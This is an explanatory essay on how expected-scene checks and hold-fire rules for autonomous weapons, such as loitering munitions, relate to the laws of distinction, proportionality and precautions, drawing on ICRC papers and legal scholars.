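# Expected-scene checks and hold-fire rules for autonomous weapons

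## What an expected-scene hold-fire rule is and which laws it serves

Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The target's surroundings can change between activation and strike. For example, a road that was empty in the morning's photographs may have a bus on it by noon. An expected-scene check guards against such changes. Planners supply the weapon with images and other data describing what they expect it to observe around its target, which together make up the expected scene. They also add a hold-fire rule, an instruction not to strike unless stated conditions hold, even if the weapon has found a target of the right type. In an expected-scene check, the condition is that the observed scene does not differ from the expected one in any way that matters.

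Most of the difficulty lies in defining "in any way that matters", and somebody has to judge whether a given rule defines it correctly. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the modern rules on attacks, must determine for every new weapon whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. To review a weapon with a scene check, a reviewer needs to know what triggers a strike and what the law requires of the people who launch it.

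### The target profile

The definition in the opening sentence is close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of December 2025, explains how such a weapon works. Its sensors measure something about the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or sound, and it strikes when the measurements match a set of conditions called its target profile. This doesn't require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC's definition includes landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The definition excludes a missile that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen.

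The person who activates such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. Richard Moyes of the British non-profit Article 36 examines the consequences in *Target Profiles* (2019). His simplest example is the mine. A common anti-personnel mine has the profile "more than 10 kg on the sensor", and an anti-vehicle mine something like "more than 150 kg". The anti-personnel mine is designed for enemy soldiers, but a farmer or a cow also weighs more than 10 kg. The profile only approximates what the users want to hit. Narrowing it reduces unwanted matches but also excludes some real targets.

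### A munition over a desert road

Suppose an army wants to destroy enemy tanks that use a desert road. It has a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area while its sensors search for a target and then dives into what it finds. Its target profile is the shape and heat signature of a type of tank. Recent images show an empty road with only sand beside it. The planners confine the munition to one stretch of the road for two hours, and nobody will approve the individual strike.

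Nobody has picked out a particular tank either, which matters for the definition of autonomous weapons that diplomats have been negotiating in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a human set the target parameters beforehand. In September 2026, hours before the group adopted its final report, the chair explained the revised wording. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the definition includes a system if its users give it a class of targets and the system itself determines which objects in that class to engage. The chair contrasted this with a particular formation that the attackers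 have themselves identified. Tanks on a given road are a class in this sense, but three specific tanks that the attackers have been watching since dawn may well not be.

### What the expected scene adds

The profile covers only the tank. The other facts that persuaded the planners (no houses, no traffic, nobody on foot) stay in the planning file, so the munition would strike a matching tank in a crowded market just as readily as on the empty road. An expected scene gives the weapon some of those facts. Planners use the profile to set what the weapon may strike, and the scene check makes the strike also depend on whether the situation is still the one they assessed. The reason for adding this check is legal. In a 2019 statement that Article 36 quotes, the ICRC held that if planners make their legal assessments in advance, the assumptions behind them must remain valid until the attack takes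 place.

A difference between the expected and observed scenes is material if it could change whether the attack is lawful. A good hold-fire rule responds only to material differences.

Images from a single morning would not show that a bus uses the road every other afternoon, so planners may add a pattern of life, meaning observations over time of who and what is usually present in an area. A scene check compares the road with the planners' assessment of that road on that day. This differs from out-of-distribution detection, a family of methods by which a machine-learning system flags inputs unlike those it was trained or tested on. Training images probably include plenty of buses, so out-of-distribution detection could fail to flag the bus even if its presence changes the legal position.

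Moyes considered a rule related to the scene check, under which the weapon strikes a target of type x unless y or z is close to it. For example, it would strike a tank unless an ambulance was nearby. He reported that the idea had come up several times in the Geneva talks, generally as a hypothetical benefit, and he was wary of it. The law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary. A list of protected objects covers only what someone thought to include, and it shifts the burden onto civilians to resemble something on it.

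An expected-scene check partly escapes that objection, because planners describe the few things they expect, and the rule can stop an attack when something unlisted appears. But it will stop attacks for many harmless unlisted things too. Moyes also worried that commanders who come to trust the weapon to avoid civilians may send it to places they know less about, so that the safeguard leads to more attacks, and this worry applies in full here. As a remedy, he suggested that operators estimate the likely civilian harm without assuming that such exceptions will work.

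### The rules that make a difference material

Under the principle of distinction in international humanitarian law (the law that governs the conduct of war), attackers may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. They may not target civilians, civilian objects, or soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

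An object can qualify as a military objective by its "nature, location, purpose or use". A tank or a warship qualifies by nature, because it is inherently military. A hotel becomes a target by use while troops are living in it, and a hill or a bridge can become one through its location or through what the enemy intends to do with it. Objects like these can gain and lose that status. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the case of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while but returns to purely civilian use before the strike. A weapon whose profile matched that bus would still hit it. Tanks seldom change status in this way, and they are also easier to distinguish from civilian objects. The ICRC's position paper contrasts a submarine's signature with that of utility trucks, which both soldiers and fleeing civilians drive. For both reasons,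 the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature.

For a tank, the scene check mainly has to cover the surroundings, because most of what makes a tank a target is part of the tank itself. If the target is a requisitioned bus, the expected scene would have to provide the evidence that the bus is a target at all. The ICRC considers such cues too varied and context-dependent for a generalised profile, and under Additional Protocol I, an object normally used by civilians is presumed to be civilian when there is doubt.

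The proportionality rule forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker must forecast both and compare them, and the rule sets no numerical threshold. Both the harm and the advantage can change. The same tank may be worth more on the eve of an offensive than a week later, and a camera over the road would not record that change. An expected-scene check can at best detect changes on the civilian side.

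Precautions in attack are the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and they must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate, they must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" means practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Some states have not joined the Protocol, including Turkey, which reminded the expert group of this in September. The ICRC regards the same duties as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

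A hold-fire rule most clearly serves the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. A gunner who sees a bus pull up can stop firing. When no person is watching, nobody can notice such a change, so the rule has to stop the attack instead.

On the ICRC's view, standing in is not enough to comply. Its position paper argues that instructions issued before an attack do not on their own amount to sufficient precautions, and that a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism does not in itself fulfil the duty either. A hold-fire rule is an advance instruction and a technical feature at once, so it meets both objections. The paper adds that if the attacker could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene and so reduced the harm to civilians, the law may require that other weapon. This is the ICRC's reading, and states differ about how much existing law demands. The premise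 underneath it is less controversial: the GGE on LAWS draft also places the legal obligations on states, warring parties and individuals, and none on machines. (Lawyers disagree about when those people must make their judgements, at launch or nearer the strike.)

### Three changes on the road, and two kinds of error

Forty minutes into the two-hour window, a sandstorm hides the verge and the colours, and nearly every part of the scene differs from the planners' images. This may make no legal difference, because a tank that still matches the profile is still a tank, and there may still be no civilians for miles. If the munition holds fire because the scene no longer matches the images, but the attack would have been lawful, that is an unneeded hold. However, a storm can also hide a bus. The attacker's duty to do everything feasible to verify the target and assess the civilian harm still applies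 in bad weather, so whether a hold was unneeded depends partly on what the sensors could still detect.

Suppose instead that the air over the same road is clear and a civilian bus has stopped beside the tank. Much less of the picture has changed. The tank matches its profile and remains a military objective, so a munition without a scene check would strike it. Whether the strike is lawful now depends on proportionality, and with forty passengers a few metres from a single tank, it probably isn't. Striking would then be a missed change, which means that the weapon strikes although a change in the scene has made the attack unlawful. If the bus is empty and its driver has run off, the expected harm might not be excessive, and holding fire would be an unneeded hold. The bus is a material difference in either case, because the definition requires only that it *could* change whether the attack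 is lawful. More than an hour of the window is also left, so suspending the attack until the bus drives on may do the army very little harm.

In the last variation the tank halts, the hatches open and the crew climbs out to surrender. The tank's shape and heat have not changed, so it still matches the profile, and it is still a military objective by nature. The visible change is a few warm figures beside a large warm object. The proportionality rule is of little help because it weighs harm to civilians, and the crew are soldiers. They are protected by the ban on attacking people who are surrendering. To be cautious, a reviewer should count a strike here as a missed change, and not let the weapon's rules rest on the argument that the strike is aimed at the tank and only happens to kill the crew. Recognising a surrender from sensor data is a hard problem in itself. Restricting the weapon to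 military objectives by nature, as the ICRC proposes, would not protect this crew, because the restriction limits what kind of object the weapon may strike and does not account for the people in it.

In these cases, larger visual changes mostly have less legal importance. The storm changes the whole picture and perhaps nothing in law, while the surrender changes a small patch of the picture but removes the right to strike at that moment. A rule that measured only how much the view had changed would rank the storm above the surrender. A more sensitive rule would catch more buses and surrenders, but it would also hold fire for more dust.

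Missing a change is the more serious error legally because it results in an unlawful attack. An unneeded hold gives up a military advantage but breaks none of the rules on attacks. However, a check that holds fire too often gives its users a reason to switch it off.

### How militaries use these weapons now

The munition over the road goes beyond most of what the ICRC describes as present practice. In a December 2025 paper, the ICRC reports that militaries typically use autonomous weapons only against things like incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons are used where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay in one place, and almost all have a human operator who watches in real time and can intervene. The paper's examples include close-in weapon systems, which shoot down missiles at short range, and active protection systems, which defend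 a vehicle against incoming projectiles. Mines are the major exception, because armies have used them with far fewer constraints. The consequences for civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

The example of the tank on the road fits the current pattern in that the tank is a military objective by nature. It otherwise fits less well, because the munition moves, anyone may drive into the area, and there may be no operator watching. An operator who is watching can check the scene by eye, so an automatic check matters most when the operator has gone or has lost the link.

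Practice seems to be moving that way. The ICRC lists the trends as more autonomy, artificial intelligence in targeting, swarms, and a wider range of targets and situations, including loitering munitions for offensive use. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (November 2026) reports that the ICRC, which works in nearly every armed conflict, is directly observing a rise in the use of autonomous weapons in combat. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official also speaks of growing reports that armed forces are testing, integrating and deploying these weapons.

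The trend's direction is reasonably clear, but its size is not, because none of these accounts includes a count and some of the best-known cases are borderline. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), relaying the *Guardian*, mentions "last-mile" drones in the Russia–Ukraine war, in which artificial intelligence takes over the steering on the final approach. If a person has already chosen the target and the software only follows it, the drone falls outside the ICRC's definition. Outsiders often cannot tell whether this is the case because, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in an individual attack.

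States have not yet agreed on new treaty limits. In August 2026 the ICRC objected that the expert group's draft had dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature, and asked states to restore it. In November the CCW's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding that it would be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Until states agree on more specific rules, a reviewer has to assess a hold-fire rule against the general law on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

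## Deciding what can be settled before launch

Under the law on precautions, planners should verify the target and weigh the likely harm to civilians. But when they launch a munition to search a road for two hours without supervision, there is no particular tank to verify yet, and nobody knows who will be near it when it turns up. The planners can try to make these assessments in advance for the whole road and the whole two hours, or they can leave part of them to the weapon. Lawyers disagree about how far the law allows either approach, and the legal weight of a scene check depends on which of them is right.

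### Judging the whole area in advance

William Boothby, formerly a senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, argued for weighing the risk to civilians before launch in *Some Legal Challenges Posed by Remote Attack*, a 2012 article in the International Review of the Red Cross. Software may be able to recognise a tank, but deciding whether the tank is worth a given risk to civilians is a different kind of task. He leaves that decision to people, who have to make it in advance because nobody will be watching when the weapon strikes.

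In the desert road example, the planners first fix the area and hours of the search. They study pattern-of-life data for that place and time, such as how many vehicles use the road and whether herders camp beside it. From the data they estimate the harm to civilians that a strike could cause anywhere in the area. They also estimate the military advantage of destroying a tank there. They launch only if they can judge both in advance and the harm would not be excessive relative to the advantage. If either estimate is guesswork, they don't launch, and the army has to find another way to attack.

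This works only in some places, such as Boothby's examples of desert, steppe and remote sea, where there are few civilians and past observation is a fair guide to the next few hours. It fails in crowded cities, where an estimate for a street at noon may be useless ten minutes later.

Boothby also limited the argument to objects, because the available technology could not reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, or from a combatant who is out of the fight. In an ICRC example, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate. Pattern-of-life data cannot settle before launch whether a person may be attacked, because a soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds.

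Military advantage may well be the less certain of the planners' two estimates, because it changes with the wider military situation. Planners who expect three tanks also cannot simply triple the value of one. On the ICRC's reading, they may consider several strikes together only if the strikes serve a common aim, such as knocking out the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise the military advantage of each strike has to justify the civilian harm expected from it. Strikes on two tanks from the same column might serve a common aim, but a strike on a straggler an hour later might not, and the munition could not distinguish the straggler from the others.

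### Assessing every possible strike

Boothby describes a method that can make an unsupervised attack lawful in suitable locations. The ICRC makes a similar method a condition for using any autonomous weapon.

The ICRC treats each selection and strike by an autonomous weapon as an attack that began at activation, the point after which the weapon needs no further human act, rather than when the weapon selected the object. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and no person takes part after activation. It finds a precedent in the law on mines, where a 1996 protocol to the CCW applies several of its rules from the moment soldiers lay a mine, which may be months before anyone steps on it.

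Users must therefore assess, at activation, whether every possible strike would be lawful. The assessment must cover the entire area and period of use, whoever or whatever might trigger the weapon, and all relevant changes that are reasonably foreseeable. On this view, sending a weapon after troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set it off. Activating a weapon without knowing what else could match its target profile is also an indiscriminate attack, and the ICRC compares it to firing blind. Users must also understand how the sensors perform at night, in bad weather and against decoys.

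How much planners must anticipate depends on the words "reasonably foreseeable". Anyone who has watched the road for a week can foresee the bus that comes every other afternoon. Families fleeing the fighting would not show up in images from before the offensive, but an army about to attack the next town ought to expect them. The rule therefore requires planners to do more than project past traffic. It does not require perfect foresight, so a strike may still go wrong even if they comply.

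Planners can assess every possible strike before launch only if not much can happen during the operation. The ICRC says that the likelihood and scale of change grow with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how unsettled the situation is. To illustrate the effect of time with invented numbers, suppose civilians arrive on the stretch of road at random, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one arrival during a search of *t* hours is then 1 − e^(−*t*/10), or about 5 per cent for half an hour, 18 per cent for two hours and 45 per cent for six. Doubling the length of the stretch would also raise the chance if the extra road has its own tracks leading onto it. The law sets no acceptable percentage, and an arrival matters only if it coincides with a strike. Real traffic is also less random than this, so planners can avoid a scheduled bus by choosing a half-hour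 when none is due.

The ICRC therefore concludes that users must work within limits. The weapon should strike only military objectives by nature, only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and within set limits on area, duration and number of strikes. It should also allow a person to supervise and intervene wherever feasible. Older treaties offer models for several of these limits. A 1907 convention required certain naval mines to become harmless once the user had lost control of them. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition engages a single object and can deactivate itself.

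Boothby's argument lets planners expect some harm and weigh it, but the ICRC's demand that civilians be absent would leave them almost nothing to weigh. States are most likely to resist this limit, since it would rule out most places where people fight. None of these limits is yet treaty law for autonomous weapons in general, although A News reports that 163 states backed a call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. A reviewer can cite the limits today as the ICRC's interpretation of existing duties, but has to expect some governments to reject that interpretation.

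### Verifying the object that the weapon strikes

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, thinks that the ICRC has put the assessment at the wrong moment. Article 57 requires attackers to take every feasible step to check that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones, and Sari reads that phrase as referring to particular people and things. An attacker can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives as a class without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry.

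That reading has considerable support. In the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who had commanded forces besieging Sarajevo, the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the character of a zone could not establish that attacks within it were lawful, and required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets. Under the military manuals of Denmark and Norway, putting a target on an approved list does not satisfy the duty to verify it. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit has moved out. Sari sums up the practice as verification that continues until the attack is carried out.

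Sari then divides the duty into four elements:

- **Gathering information** about the object and the situation around it.
- **Assessing reliability**, which means judging how far to trust that information.
- **Legal characterisation**, the judgement that the object is a military objective and that no other rule forbids attacking it.
- **Individuation**, or confirming that the thing the weapon is about to hit is the thing to which the other three steps relate.

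In an ordinary planned strike under NATO doctrine, headquarters staff carry out the first three elements using a folder of intelligence about a known target, and may finish weeks before the attack. The crew carries out the last element by positively identifying the target just before engaging it. An autonomous weapon that searches for its own target has no crew to do this, so the weapon itself has to pick out the individual target.

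How much else it does depends on the design, and Sari compares two configurations. The first follows the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks air-defence radars. The Harpy flies to an area its users have set, detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signatures and dives on a match. The second is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with automatic target recognition. Normally, the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Sari imagines a wider use, in which such a weapon searches an area for two categories of target, for example mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, and selects among those it finds.

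| Element | Harpy configuration | SPICE-250 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Planners compile the signature library; the weapon detects emissions | Planners construct the target profiles; the weapon searches with an optical sensor |
| Assessing reliability | Planners set the required confidence; the weapon compares the emission with the library | Planners set the required confidence; the weapon compares the image with learned features |
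| Legal characterisation | Planners, before launch | Planners, before launch, though the line blurs if the weapon adjusts its own profiles |
| Individuation | The weapon, from the emission itself, striking as soon as it has a match | The weapon, which classifies, ranks and tracks objects until it strikes |

The two differ mainly in what the weapon detects. The Harpy detects hostile emissions, which define its target category, so a match applies the planners' legal judgement directly. A weapon that relies on learned visual features detects only proxies for the legally relevant ones. If it has learned to recognise guns partly by something that also appears on farm machinery, it may strike farm machinery even if the planners characterised the target category correctly.

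Even the simpler configuration lacks a scene check. According to Sari, the Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting, which is a kind of hold-fire rule but concerns only the radar. In HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warns that a munition of this sort might dive on a radar that stands on infrastructure civilians also use. It would have verified its target correctly, because the radar is a military objective by nature. But nobody would have assessed the effect on the infrastructure unless planners had surveyed every site in the area where a radar might stand.

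Sari thinks that this second assessment cannot be complete at launch either. The proportionality rule requires comparing the harm and the advantage of attacking a specific objective, which is impossible before the weapon has selected one. He cites Daniele Amoroso, an Italian legal scholar, who accepts calculating proportionality at the planning stage only for weapons that do not loiter and that carry out deliberate missions. The munition over the road loiters, so Amoroso's condition directly challenges Boothby's method.

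The planners still have the duty, and Sari describes three ways to meet it. They can have the weapon send back what it sees so that people make the assessment, which will almost certainly slow the attack. They can automate the assessment, which Sari thinks current systems cannot do. Or they can program the weapon to disengage as soon as it detects a risk to civilians or civilian objects, so that it never makes an attack that requires the assessment. An expected-scene check is a version of this third option. Sari warns that this option would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that civilian objects would be harder to avoid than civilians. Even a desert road may have a culvert, a power line or a well beside it.

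All this does little to weaken the ICRC's rule for the Harpy configuration. If planners can truthfully say that anything in the area with that signature is an enemy radar, their statement already covers the radar that turns up. The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, and could count the final match as one. Sari replies that nobody can separate the technical from the legal so neatly, because comparing a signal with a profile to a set level of confidence is already part of verification. But he also concedes that the Harpy's match calls for no separate judgement about what the object is, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the match.

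The disagreement becomes real when the planners' general statement is less reliable. "Anything here that looks like this is an enemy tank" may hold for two hours, but "No civilian will be within fifty metres of it" is a forecast about traffic and may be false by the time the munition finds a tank. Sari argues that those who reserve all legal assessment to people face a dilemma. If such assessments must be complete before activation, and part of them cannot be, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC itself does not draw. Otherwise, they must admit that a machine can perform some of the assessment. The ICRC can avoid this dilemma by restricting these weapons to places where the general statements are reliable, which is the purpose of its limits. The weapons then could not be used on the road whenever anyone else might be on it.

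### Whether a person has to perform the analysis

Jensen (2020), an American law professor, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law does not forbid a machine from performing any part of the assessment that has to happen after launch. In his reading, Article 57 requires attackers to complete an analysis but does not require them to use human judgement to do so. He thinks regulators should ask whether an attack complies with the law and pay less attention to who or what made it comply. The legal standard would then be the best possible application of the rules, which might in future be better than any human could manage.

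The text of Article 57(2) leaves room for this. Even if "those who plan or decide upon an attack" means people, as the ICRC holds, the article can place a duty on them without saying which tools they may use to fulfil it. Boothby has come to a similar view. Sari reports that in a 2016 book Boothby doubted whether autonomous attack decisions could comply with the law in the foreseeable future, except in unusual battle spaces without civilians. By 2025 he was calling the article "agnostic" about whether a human or some other entity takes the precautions.

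States disagree about whether the law requires human control. Jensen quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said that human control could be a useful means of implementing the law but should not be an end in itself. Britain told the Geneva talks that direct human involvement in every detailed action may be neither practical nor desirable. Greece and Germany maintain that the law requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets. Jensen infers that there is no consensus and therefore no existing prohibition. There is plainly no consensus, but the conclusion that no prohibition exists is less secure. The ICRC's case rests on its reading of existing treaty duties, and disagreement among states about a treaty's meaning doesn't show that the permissive reading is correct.

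Jensen also quotes a practical objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. The terms of the targeting rules are vague, perhaps by design, to leave room for context and expert judgement, but a system that learns from examples needs precise labels. Such labels hardly exist for proportionality, because there is no agreed collection of strikes that experts have marked "excessive" or "not excessive". Jensen answers that these obstacles are technological and conceptual, and that none is an insurmountable legal barrier. That may be true, but somebody who has to approve a weapon this year still faces them.

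An expected-scene check avoids part of the difficulty because the machine only has to detect whether something is present that was absent from the expected scene, such as a bus-sized object near the tank. That is hard, but it is easier than judging whether destroying one tank justifies killing forty passengers. People decided in advance, when they wrote the hold-fire rule, that such an object should stop the strike. Even someone who insists that people must make the legal judgements could accept much of this, provided that the machine always holds fire whenever the result of the check is uncertain.

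Sari takes a position between Jensen and the ICRC. If people can feasibly do some of the verification, and with more confidence than the machine, the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. If their involvement would slow the attack so much that the military advantage almost disappears, the law may permit delegating all four elements, as long as the machine can verify targets to the necessary standard. Whoever wants to delegate would therefore have to justify it; an army with a working video link to its munition, for example, would have to explain why nobody was using it.

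### The legal weight of a scene check

A scene check could play either of two roles in a lawful attack. It could guard against error by planners who have already found that every strike they can foresee would be lawful. Or it could be part of the legal assessment itself, so that the launch is lawful only because the weapon will check the scene again before it strikes.

Suppose the planners know that the bus will pass at some point between two and four o'clock, the only hours when they expect tanks. If the check is only an aid, they can foresee a strike that would probably be unlawful, so they must shorten the search, move it or call it off. If the check is part of the assessment, they may be able to keep the full two hours and rely on the munition to hold fire while the bus is near a tank. The check can make attacks possible, as well as prevent them, only when it is part of the assessment.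 That is the worry Moyes raises about safeguards that encourage riskier launches.

Some states would reject the second role. Sari cites a 2021 study by Vincent Boulanin, Laura Bruun and Netta Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which recorded these states' view that attackers cannot replace the evaluation in Article 57 with preprogrammed precautionary mechanisms. The study's examples of such mechanisms are fail-safes and self-destruct devices, and a hold-fire rule is at least closely related to these. The study also left open how long an assessment made before activation stays valid afterwards.

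The ICRC holds that technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty of precautions. Planners therefore cannot argue that they have done enough because the weapon has a scene check, but they can still give the check some weight. Users already rely on one technical feature, the target profile, when they work out which strikes are possible. The ICRC also says that technical features bear directly on the choice between autonomous weapons, and that the law may sometimes require users to prefer one that a person can quickly deactivate. By the same logic, if two munitions differ only in that one has a working scene check, an army that could use either would find it hard to justify choosing the one without it.

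The ICRC holds that only people should assess, among other things, whether the machine's processes are "sufficient" for the attack to comply with the law. A planner might have solid evidence that the munition detects buses in this terrain and light, and judge from it that the munition will not strike near one. That judgment is a human assessment of a technical process, but the ICRC does not say whether the planner may then treat a bus strike as no longer possible. A strict reader would say no, because the ICRC wants these weapons used only where there are no civilians.

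On Sari's account, the check can be part of the assessment itself, in both verification and proportionality. Verification requires attackers to confirm that the object is a military objective and that no other rule prohibits the attack. When the tank's crew climbs out to surrender, the tank is still a military objective but another rule may prohibit the attack, so a weapon that cannot detect the change has not completed verification. For proportionality, the weapon disengages instead of attempting a judgement it cannot make. Sari also argues that any weapon that withholds fire when its confidence falls below a set level gives effect to the legal presumption of civilian status. Whether the level is right is then a question of the system's adequacy, judged by whether a reasonable commander would have accepted it.

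That question has no agreed numerical answer. Sari describes how national positions differ. Britain gives the benefit of the doubt only where doubt is substantial. Norway requires that a target be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest, good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Sari prefers a standard that varies with the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Commanders can apply such a standard case by case, but a weapon needs a setting before launch. If the check is part of the legal assessment, choosing that setting is a legal decision, and engineers should not make it alone.

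Jensen's approach gives the check the most weight but also holds it to the highest standard. The check could perform part of the analysis, but only if it did so as well as the best available method, human or machine. He also cites the duty of constant care to spare civilians, which the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to the law on cyber operations, interprets as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. Jensen applies this duty to autonomous systems. If he is right, a munition that receives no new information about civilians after launch would have some difficulty meeting the duty even over an empty desert, and a scene check is one of the few ways to supply that information when there is no operator.

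A reviewer's safest course is to ask whether the attack would be lawful without the check. If every reasonably foreseeable strike would still be lawful, the check is an extra safeguard and its failures matter less, though it must not become a reason to widen the search. If the attack is lawful only with the check, the state concerned must accept that a machine may perform this part of the assessment, there must be evidence that the check works in the conditions of this attack, and people must have no feasible way of doing the job better. The planners' information must also be fresh, since the ICRC expects attackers to keep collecting it up to launch and, where feasible, during the attack. A reviewer who approves a weapon on this basis should make the approval conditional on the check, so that a commander knows the approval no longer applies if the munition has lost its camera or the only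 images of the road are a week old.

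## Describing the expected scene

Reviewers usually assess a weapon long before anyone has chosen a road for it to search. A state must review a weapon when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts it, according to a background paper in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the report of an expert meeting in Geneva. Reviewers therefore have no images of the road to approve. They can only set a standard that planners must meet each time they describe a scene, such as how recent the images must be, and the state must write that standard into the instructions for using the weapon. According to the same paper, the permitted circumstances may turn out so limited or complex that prohibiting the weapon's use altogether would be more appropriate.

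### Where the idea comes from

It is unclear who first proposed giving a weapon images of the expected contact zone and having it hold fire if conditions there differ. Legal and technical writers had suggested most parts of the idea by the mid-2010s, usually while discussing other subjects.

In the 2012 journal issue *New technologies and warfare*, Alan Backstrom and Ian Henderson gave an overview of the legal and engineering issues that new weapons raise for reviewers. One of these is automatic target recognition, in which software compares sensor data with stored descriptions of targets. In its 2014 paper, the ICRC thought that existing technology could do this for an object's shape and dimensions, and for its location if it was fixed. It called this a mechanical exercise that would be reliable only in predictable, uncluttered surroundings. A robotics specialist at the meeting similarly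 said that robots in general could outperform people at well-defined tasks if they were programmed with information about the environment, but could not adapt to unexpected changes.

The same paper also reports the view of Michael Schmitt, an American law professor, that algorithms could in theory measure doubt, and that the hard part would be choosing how much doubt should stop an attack. Boothby returned to the subject in *Autonomous Attack* (2015), which asks how the rules on precautions can sensibly apply when machines make the evaluative decisions.

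In *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, Brehm (2017) argues that people must exercise continuous or at least frequent control over each attack, and must limit it in space and time so that they can recognise changing circumstances and adjust. A scene check serves the same purpose, but someone who accepts Brehm's argument could use it only to alert a human supervisor, not to replace one.

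*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) is more permissive. It argues that the principle of distinction regulates the use of weapons, so the principle limits when, where and how forces may deploy autonomous weapons but cannot support a blanket ban on them. If so, the expected scene also gives investigators a record of the circumstances in which the planners believed the attack would be lawful.

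### Matching pictures to find a position

Missiles carried stored pictures of the ground decades before the debate over autonomous weapons. In 1952 the US Air Force began fitting its Matador missile with a system called ATRAN. An aircraft first flew the route and recorded its radar returns on 35 mm film. The missile carried a copy of the film, compared it with the returns from its own radar and steered to correct any error, so it could fly only routes that had already been mapped.

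Later cruise missiles used terrain contour matching, or TERCOM. A radar altimeter measured the height above the ground at intervals, and the missile searched a stored height map for the same sequence of rises and falls. A match gave the missile's position and direction, which it used to correct the drift in its other navigation instruments. The American Tomahawk added a camera system called DSMAC for the final approach. Before launch, a mainframe computer used satellite photographs to predict how the ground would look from low altitude. In flight, DSMAC reduced its camera images to patterns of contrast, averaged them and compared the result with the stored patterns.

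This resembles an expected-scene check, but DSMAC compared pictures to work out where the missile was. The ground never looked exactly like the prediction, because of the season and other unexpected changes, so the designers made the system filter out such differences. When the aim is to locate the missile, a bus on the road is another difference to filter out, much like a patch of snow.

The bus is also small. Suppose, for illustration, that a stored image covers 200 by 200 metres at one pixel per metre, or 40,000 pixels. A bus 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide covers about 30 of them, less than 0.1 per cent. If a match requires only that most of the image agrees, the bus has almost no effect on the result. A record of successful image-matching guidance therefore does not show that a scene check will work, because guidance is a different task. The older technique is still useful, because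 a weapon must know which stretch of road it is observing before it can compare that stretch with the expected scene.

### Reference images

The most direct way to describe a scene is to store pictures of it and have the weapon look for differences. This can detect things the planners didn't anticipate, such as a donkey cart. But the pictures don't indicate which details matter. A plain comparison treats a change in the colour of the sand the same as an object on the verge, even though the planners cared about the verge being empty and not about the sand.

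A reviewer should ask how old the images are, but a single date is not enough, because the things in a picture go out of date at different rates. A road may stay the same for years, while a tent may be gone tomorrow and a parked car within the hour, so for anything that can move, a photograph is evidence only about the moment it was taken.

The viewing angle matters because a satellite photographs roofs from above, while a munition flying low may record mostly walls. Software can calculate the low view from the satellite image, but it has to fill in anything the image doesn't show, such as people under an awning. The season affects both how a place looks and how people use it. After rain, a desert verge may turn green, which is harmless in itself, but herders may also bring their animals there, and a strike could then harm them.

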